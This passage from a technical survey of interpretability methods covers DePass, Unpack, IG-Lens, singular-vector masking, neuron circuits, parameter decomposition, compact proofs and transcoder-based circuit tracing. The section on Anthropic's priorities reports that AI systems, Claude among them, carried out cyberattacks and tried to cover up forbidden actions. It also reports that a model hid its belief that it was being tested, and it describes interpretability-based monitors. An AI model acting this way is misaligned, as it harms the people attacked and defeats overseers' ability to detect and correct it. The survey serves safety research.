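Golden called the models "locally linear" in the preprint's title but explained in the text that the map is accurate only at the exact input and would be extremely different a short distance away. The journal version uses the more accurate term "pointwise" linear. Golden argued that nearby inputs matter less in language models, because real prompts contain only embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. But people who ask why a model wrote "cup" usually also want to know what it would have written after another word, which requires a new run and a new map.

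### DePass

One can also split the stream into parts and follow each part through the frozen model, without building matrices. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with parts that stand for input tokens, attention heads, neurons or chosen directions. The parts add up to the original stream vector at every layer. Normalisation divides every part by the stored divisor, and attention moves every part with the stored weights.

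For MLPs, DePass fixes each neuron's activation and divides its output among the parts. If part $m$ contributes $a_m$ to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the total remains exact. But the softmax is a convention, and Hong and colleagues compared it with other ways of dividing the output. It makes every share positive, even that of a part that pushes the neuron's input down. In the toy model, "tea" contributes −0.6 to the first neuron's normalised input and "green" contributes 3.6. The detached Jacobian divides the neuron's activation of 3 in the same way, into −0.6 and 3.6. The softmax rule, applied to these numbers, gives "tea" 0.04 and "green" 2.96. This changes the sign of the contribution of "tea" to the logit of "cup":

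| Exact split of the logit of "cup" | "green" | "tea" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Detached Jacobian | 3.24 | −0.24 | 3 |
| DePass | 2.98 | 0.02 | 3 |

Since the sum doesn't distinguish between such splits, Hong and colleagues tested DePass by masking the highest-scoring tokens in factual questions and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. On Llama 2 13B, it fell further when they chose the tokens by DePass scores than by gradient-based or attention-based scores. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

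A more practical test used prompts that contained false information. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful activations, used DePass to find the tokens responsible, and masked them. On one set of factual questions, Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% correctly without the false information and 10.2% with it. Masking the tokens raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens. DePass did better than the earlier method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

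These tests show that DePass finds tokens that matter to the output. They support its ranking of tokens, but not the exact size it assigns to each contribution.

### Unpack: attention and MLPs as lookups

The detached Jacobian and DePass both leave out how a head chooses where to attend. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tried to include it with a method called Unpack. It rests on a view of MLPs that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which an MLP looks things up much as an attention head does. Both have the form

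$$\phi(S)\, U$$

where the scores $S$ measure how well the input matches a set of keys, $\phi$ turns scores into weights, and $U$ holds the values that the weights select:

| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Key vectors at earlier positions | Input weights of the neurons |
| Function $\phi$ | Softmax | Activation function |
| Values | Value vectors, mapped by $W_O$ | Output directions of the neurons |

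An attention head computes its lookup keys and values from the text, while an MLP's are fixed weights.

Unpack runs the model once and then works backwards from the logit of a chosen token:

1. Each head, MLP and embedding that wrote to the final stream receives credit equal to its direct logit attribution.
2. A head divides its credit among the positions it attended to, and an MLP divides its credit among its neurons.
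3. Each neuron passes its credit to the earlier components that contributed to its input. A head passes a third of its credit to the components that shaped its query, a third to those that shaped the keys, and a third to those that shaped the values.
4. The procedure repeats until all credit reaches the token embeddings.

Recording the route each unit of credit takes gives a list of paths. These resemble the paths from path expansion, but they apply to one prompt and include the MLPs. Attribution graphs similarly trace one prompt, but through a trained replacement model.

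Chen and colleagues compared the strength of the connections in this graph with the effects of removing them. They measured a component's connection to later heads by how much the component changes those heads' attention scores, and its connection to later MLPs by the size of its effect on the neurons' inputs. To remove the connections, they subtracted the component's output from the input to all later heads or all later MLPs, then recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between connection strength and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

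The test used about five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. That probably makes a high rank correlation easier to get than it would be with components that have similar scores. The test also included no simpler baseline, such as the length of each component's output. These scores come from the connections alone, before Unpack passes any credit backwards, so the correlations don't test steps 2 to 4.

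A test on a known circuit covers those steps. GPT-2 small can complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", a task called indirect object identification. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that perform this task. They used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with its value from a different prompt. In their account, some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others use this signal to suppress "Bob", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

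Chen and colleagues started Unpack at the receiving heads in this account, over 100 prompts, and ranked the earlier heads that feed them:

| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | Prompts and heads where found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to suppression heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to suppression heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
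| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The suppression heads' rank depends on the branch, and among the inputs to the name movers' keys their median rank was only 10. This agrees with path patching. The detached Jacobian could not show it because it freezes queries and keys. However, Chen and colleagues knew which heads to start from, and they left the heads of layer 0, the model's first layer, out of the ranking. They consider it an open question whether Unpack could find an unknown circuit.

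### Conventions in Unpack

Chen and colleagues argue that two assumptions, the lookup form and the additive residual stream, determine the structure of the graph. The amounts of credit also depend on choices that these assumptions do not settle. Unpack gives the query, key and value branches equal weight, freezes the divisor in LayerNorm and leaves out the biases. In step 2, it divides a component's credit according to how much each position or neuron contributed along the direction of the component's actual output.

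Many heads attend strongly to the first token of a text but take almost nothing from it. The alternative of dividing a head's credit among tokens in proportion to its attention weights can therefore give that token too much credit. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the first token received the most credit on 32% of the prompts for indirect object identification, compared with 0% under their own rule.

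The most important choice is how to handle cancellation. Suppose two earlier components contribute 10 and −9 to a neuron's input of 1. Dividing each contribution by the sum gives the components 10 and −9 times the neuron's credit, and such factors can become enormous after several layers. Unpack therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example it divides by $0.8 \times 19 = 15.2$, so the components receive 0.66 and −0.59 times the credit. Their combined share is only 7% of the credit, and the rest is lost.

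Unpack's credits therefore do not add up exactly. They would without the lower limit, but their ranking of the tokens was then about as good as chance. Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by removing tokens in order of credit and checking whether the target's probability fell faster when they started with the highest-credit tokens than when they started with the lowest. It did for 8 of 15 prompts without the limit, and for all 15 with limits from 0.2 to 2. The tests did not vary the branch weights.

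### Contribution and causal effect

All these methods measure a component's contribution, meaning its share of the computation that actually took place. A component's causal effect is how much the output changes when someone alters the component and lets the rest of the model change in response. The two can differ even when a method freezes only the final divisor, as the errors of direct logit attribution show.

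Unpack shows another difference. Heads in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present. Chen and colleagues found this by comparing the original prompts with matched ones that contained three different names, so that no name repeated and there was nothing to suppress. They traced what feeds the suppression heads in both cases:

| Head | Share of credit, original prompts | Share of credit, matched prompts |
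|---|---|---|
| Head 0 in layer 3, detects repeated tokens | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Head 5 in layer 5, an induction head | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Head 1 in layer 0 | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| Head 11 in layer 0 | 13.86% | 14.40% |

On the original prompts alone, the layer-0 heads look most important. The comparison shows that their credit has little to do with the task, and Chen and colleagues liken them to a bias term, which adds the same amount whatever the input. Credit on one prompt therefore can't separate what a model always does from what it does for this task. Early components still matter, since removing the token embeddings from the input of later MLPs raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every Pythia model.

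Finding that out required comparing a second set of prompts, although the method was meant to avoid such comparisons by using a single run. A suitable second set does not always exist. Chen and colleagues also applied Unpack to a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The known connections ranked in the top four when they excluded layer-0 components, but between about 4 and 10 when they included those components. They had no matched prompts for this task to justify the exclusion.

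### Splitting a probability across layers

The methods so far divide logits or final vectors. Dividing a probability is harder because the softmax is nonlinear. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposed an exact split of a token's probability across layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of that token if one applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a stream vector $h$. For chosen layers $L_1, \dots, L_k$, ending with the last one, the contribution of layer $L_j$ is

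$$f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}})$$

where $h_{L_0}$ is a baseline vector. Nguyen derived this from integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a path between two points, but the default version needs no derivatives. The sum is exact because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In the "green tea" model, with the embedding of "tea" as the baseline, the probability of "cup" is 86.7% at the start, 30.9% after the head and 86.7% after the MLP. The head therefore contributes −55.8 percentage points and the MLP +55.8.

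Nguyen applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B answering a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the word "capital", almost all of the probability appeared by layer 12. For the last piece of "Hanoi", layer 16 contributed the most, 0.59. These numbers depend on which layers are chosen, because each chosen layer's number also includes the contributions of the omitted layers before it.

IG-Lens credits a layer only for information that the unembedding can decode immediately. If layer 5 writes information that layer 15 turns into the answer, layer 15 gets the credit. Nguyen calls this "the price of exactness" and recommends other methods for measuring a layer's total effect. Nguyen also proposed testing whether a prediction's probability falls most when the layer to which IG-Lens attributes the prediction is removed, but has not reported results.

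## Getting from an exact form to one a person can read

Most exact forms of a network are too large to read. The token-to-token form of a one-layer attention-only model has about 60 billion entries, and the linear map for a single prompt has 16.8 million entries per token in a model with $d = 4096$. A person can study only a small part of such a form, and that part doesn't compute the same outputs as the whole. Anyone who shortens an exact form therefore has to measure how much the omitted part affects the outputs.

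### Singular vectors of the weights

The singular value decomposition, which Golden used on the linear maps for single prompts, also works on a head's merged matrix:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here the equality holds on all inputs, and the sum has at most 64 terms in GPT-2 small.

Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the merged QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small in this way, along with the two matrices of every MLP. They then trained a mask, a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each term, and left the weights alone. The training loss was

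$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's and is zero only if they agree. The second part pushes the masks towards zero. So the decomposition is exact, and the approximation comes from the masks.

| Task | Terms removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
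| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Completing a later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The percentages understate the size of the computation. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked term still receives activations, but from a second prompt that is similar to the first and has a different correct answer. A term that computes the same thing on both prompts can therefore get a mask of zero even if the model needs it. The remaining terms are mainly those that distinguish the two prompts.

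Some of these terms are readable. Head 6 in layer 9 is one of the "name movers" in the circuit for indirect object identification. Its seventh term separates names (average activation 3.52) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.44). Its 28th term responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and its first term responds almost only to the first token of the text. A single label such as "name mover" leaves out these differences.

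A simpler way to shorten the sum is to keep the terms with the largest singular values. For a given number of terms, this gives the smallest total squared error in the matrix entries. However, a term's contribution to the output has length $\sigma_k\,|v_k \cdot x|$, which also depends on the input. Suppose the singular values are 10 and 1, and the input has components 0.1 along $v_1$ and 5 along $v_2$. The contributions then have lengths 1 and 5, so dropping the term with the smaller singular value loses most of the output. Ahmad and colleagues found that their trained masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the terms with the largest singular values.

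Singular vectors also have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can't have more of them than its rank, but the functions a network learns need not obey either rule. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the 2 × 5 weight matrix has only two singular terms, so at least one must mix several features. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's own subroutines.

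### The network's own neurons

An MLP's output is already an exact sum over its neurons, so it needs no further decomposition if a few neurons account for most of its effect on a given task.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The paper used four sentence patterns, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding the neurons and 40 for testing them. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

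To rank the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by a gradient that estimates the neuron's effect on the logit difference between the two verbs. The gradient comes from RelP, which freezes attention weights, normalisation divisors and the sigmoid inside SiLU. Where a gated neuron multiplies two quantities, RelP gives each half the credit. This is another convention, but here it affects only the ranking, because the test uses the original model with its real nonlinearities.

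In the test, the top-ranked neurons keep their activations, and every other neuron takes its average over a dataset. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\bar m(C) - \bar m(\varnothing)}{\bar m(M) - \bar m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, and a model $\varnothing$ with all neurons at their averages. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the method counts the same neuron at two token positions twice. Averaging out the 200 neurons and keeping all the others removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

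Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are axes of the residual stream. Circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. This fits the argument that the stream's axes are arbitrary, while the activation function singles out the neurons.

Although the neurons are an exact basis, the circuit of 200 neurons is not an exact rewrite. It leaves attention in place and replaces the other neurons' activations with constants. Its score compares averages, so if the circuit overshoots the model's logit difference by 2 on one sentence and undershoots it by 2 on another, the errors cancel. The score also doesn't measure how well the circuit matches the model's logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

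Two hundred neurons are still a lot to read, and there are many more connections between them. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

Arora and colleagues cut their example circuit further by hand to make it readable. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic method found 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their labels describe, but not that they are enough to produce the answer, since the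 other 234 neurons were still running. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements in architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that, in general, a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. This is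 hard to reconcile with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that the weaker activations of a neuron in Gemma form several distinct clusters. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a reader would still have to work out how hundreds of them interact on each prompt.

### Splitting the weights into trained components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call a neuron-by-neuron description perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They proposed splitting the weights themselves into components that can cut across neurons, heads and layers. If $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights, they look for components with

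$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

such that only a few components matter on any one input. Many sums satisfy this equation, so they trained the components with three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights.
2. The minimality loss compares outputs. For each input, the method uses gradients to pick the $k$ most influential components and runs the network with only those. The loss is the difference from the original output.
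3. The simplicity loss penalises components that spread over many layers or have a high rank.

This method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), takes a lot of compute because each component is as large as the whole network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the large components with rank-1 matrices called subcomponents, each belonging to one weight matrix. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. A small trained function predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Another loss pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent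 can therefore have an importance of zero only if removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged.

"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" tested its method, SPD, on toy networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. For the network with five features in two dimensions, SPD was allowed 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the five columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99.3% of the right length. APD, an earlier method, had also found the five directions, but its components were about 10% too short.

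A harder toy network had to compute 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the MLP's input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that were active together and so formed a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen $k$, though they were unsure beforehand which result to expect. Both methods train their parts to add up to the same weights, so checking the sum doesn't show which split is right.

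### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor called VPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out only the embedding and unembedding. VPD adds a remainder $\Delta$ to the subcomponents of each weight matrix:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Like an error term, the remainder makes the sum exact by definition, but it is a fixed matrix that works for every input. Its causal importance is always zero, so the method trains the model to run with any fraction of it. VPD has five losses:

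| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do as much damage as possible |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | A large $\Delta$ |

The first two losses require that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination, not only all together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

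The rule also excludes lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training example, with weights chosen to give the right output, and treat only that component as important on that example. It would match every training output but reveal nothing about the network. It fails once the "unimportant" components are partly switched on, because they interfere with one another.

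The resulting decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 are important at an average token. Removing the others costs accuracy:

| What runs | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

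The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents that a person might read perform like a much less trained model.

The gap is larger under adversarial masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues found by searching for the most damaging way to remove subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so the predictions barely resembled the original's. The researchers have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, since the search can exploit random interference between nearly inactive parts.

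The decomposition as a whole is no shorter than the weights. Each subcomponent of this model contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so all 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. Any reduction comes from having to consider only about 2% of the subcomponents at each token.

In return, VPD can describe attention in a new way, through mechanisms that several heads share. Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both sums of subcomponents, every attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, exact once it includes the remainders. In the second attention layer, one such pair produces much of the attention to the previous few tokens in several heads at once, so someone studying one head at a time would find the same mechanism repeatedly. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that pair's query subcomponent, attention to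 recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other query subcomponents had very little effect.

The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend on the network rather than the settings. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

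Explaining a single prediction still requires choosing between a short explanation and a robust one. For the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 subcomponents makes the same prediction when everything else is turned off, but fails completely under adversarial masks. For the similar prediction after "< u", the graph that Bushnaq and colleagues selected with adversarial masks has 162 subcomponents. The connections in both graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on its prompt, but not the function that links them, so computing the output still requires the original model.

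As a practical test, they changed the output direction of one subcomponent by hand so that the model would finish emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had picked this task because the model seemed to have subcomponents specifically for emoticons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Losses and KL divergences are averages over samples. A stricter test of a shortened description is to prove something with it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for one-layer, one-head transformers that read $K$ numbers and output the largest. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each proof is a computation on the weights that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy.

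The simplest way to prove a bound on the model's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. The bound is tight because it equals the true accuracy, and the proof can be written without understanding the model. But the proof's length grows exponentially as the model takes more numbers. With ten, it would cover about $10^{18}$ inputs.

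A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head's output is a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case therefore arises when the remaining numbers are as alike as possible. The proof then only has to check combinations of three different numbers, of which there are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$, along with how often each occurs. The resulting bound is slightly looser because it applies the worst case to many inputs on which the model does better.

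A still shorter proof has to avoid checking combinations one by one. Gross and colleagues approximated the expanded QK matrix by a simple pattern in which the attention score rises with the size of the number. The approximation leaves a remainder with no visible structure, and the bound becomes much weaker because the proof has to allow for the worst effect this remainder could have.

As an invented example, suppose 100 leftover terms each change a logit by 0.1, up or down at random. The total change is typically about 1, but a proof that uses only the terms' sizes must allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 4, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof can't confirm it. Checking the actual signs would tighten the bound but make the proof long again. The problem gets worse when several matrices with remainders are multiplied together, since the worst cases compound.

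Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more faithfully gave tighter bounds. They identified compounding unstructured errors as a key obstacle to extending the method. VPD's results suggest that the obstacle also exists in language models, since parts that matter little under random masks can do great damage under the worst combination of masks.

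### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which produced much of the work on path expansion and superposition, has moved away from the goal of a complete description. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Over the preceding year, the team had shifted most of its effort to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

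Anthropic's team had two reasons besides the difficulty for moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed to find out what had led to particular incidents. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so misbehaviour is harder to catch by reading what they write. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

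Some of Anthropic's newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a residual stream vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding.

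These descriptions are far easier to read than singular vectors or subcomponents, but they don't equal the network on any input. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

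## Transcoders and other approximate replacement models

An exact form becomes approximate when it is shortened, but replacement models, which are usually built from transcoders, are approximate from the start. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a method that uses transcoders to trace computations and tried it on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

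### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. It receives the same input $n$ as the MLP it imitates and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, n + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(n) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each coordinate $f_k$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector $w_k$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what activates it. Its decoder vector $u_k$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it adds to the stream. A ReLU neuron has the same two vectors, but a transcoder usually has far more features than the stream has dimensions, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. The loss is

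$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(n) - \mathrm{TC}(n) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a sparsity penalty that pushes activations towards zero. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active features but increases the reconstruction error.

Sparse autoencoders have almost the same formula as transcoders, but they reconstruct their own input instead of predicting the MLP's output, which makes them awkward for tracing circuits. If one autoencoder describes the activations before an MLP and another describes them afterwards, any link between their features runs through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but this doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

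With transcoders in place of the MLPs, no neurons remain between the features. If feature $k$ belongs to an earlier layer than feature $m$, its direct contribution to the input of $m$'s ReLU at the same token is

$$f_k\,(w_m \cdot u_k)$$

apart from the later layer's normalisation, which divides this by a number that depends on the text. The activation $f_k$ depends on the text as well, but the dot product is fixed. It is a virtual weight, like those that path expansion uses between attention heads. For a contribution that travels from position $j$ to position $i$ through a head, one multiplies by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and puts $W_{OV}$ between the two vectors.

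The same calculation works for token embeddings. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct contributions were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. Researchers can therefore guess what the feature detects without running the model on any text.

To check readability, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which model each feature came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. They judged each feature only by its strongest activations, where a pattern is easiest to find.

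### Cross-layer transcoders

If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal, separate transcoders will represent it with a separate feature in each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers as well as their own:

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

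Here $x^\ell$ is the stream that enters the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of that MLP. JumpReLU passes on values above a learned threshold and sets all others to zero. A feature in the first of 17 layers has one encoder vector and 17 decoder vectors.

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_k \tanh\big(c\, \lVert u_k^{\ell} \rVert\, f_k^{\ell}\big)$$

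where $u_k^\ell$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty hardly grows once a feature is clearly active. It comes closer to counting active features than Dunefsky and colleagues' penalty, which also makes strong activations costly.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The resulting circuits are much simpler than those from separate transcoders for each layer. The drawback is that a feature can write directly to a later layer, such as layer 15, even where the original model built up the result in several steps.

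### Circuit tracing and its error terms

Circuit tracing starts from a full replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder supplies the output of every MLP and the attention layers run as usual. Small errors in early layers change the inputs of later ones, so the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. For the 18-layer model, the best version's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse, as did the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

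A match of 50% is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder features, and freeze the attention weights and divisors at their stored values.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

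The result reproduces the original logits exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's JumpReLU, so the input to each JumpReLU is a sum of contributions from token embeddings, earlier features and error terms. An attribution graph shows the embeddings, features and error terms as nodes and their contributions as edges.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, which in turn feed features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out because attention is frozen.

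Even for short prompts, a graph can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. An alternative to graphs for single prompts is to read the fixed weights between features directly. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of small numbers, but generally found these weights harder to interpret because of interference between features.

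The exact match comes from the error terms, which would produce it even for a transcoder that always predicted zero. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so whatever produced the errors stays unexplained.

The replacement score measures the share of influence that reaches the output through features alone, without involving error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed it for nine open-source transcoders, two of them cross-layer. The median over prompts ranged from 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B to 0.66 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so between a third and three fifths of the influence involved error nodes.

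The problem isn't limited to language models. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, which generates images from text. When they traced features of the image, error nodes carried 30% of the attribution and earlier features 46%. (Their error nodes also include parts of the graph that they had no computing time to expand.)

Incomplete graphs can still be useful. When asked for a "white stop sign", FLUX.1 tends to draw a red one. On eight such prompts, Mazur and colleagues got the requested colour in 36.2% of images from the unmodified model, 56.2% after suppressing a feature for red, and 82.1% after also suppressing three features chosen using the graph. Choosing the three by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 76.7%, which is not significantly worse, but it destroyed the object in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8%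 when the graph was used.

Because two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

### Four ways to measure the fit

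Claims that a replacement model is "faithful" can refer to quite different measurements:

- Reconstruction error compares the outputs of the MLP and its replacement. Papers usually give it as a fraction of the variance in the MLP's output.
- Next-token agreement is the share of positions at which the original and the replacement model rank the same token first.
- KL divergence compares their full probability distributions over the next token.
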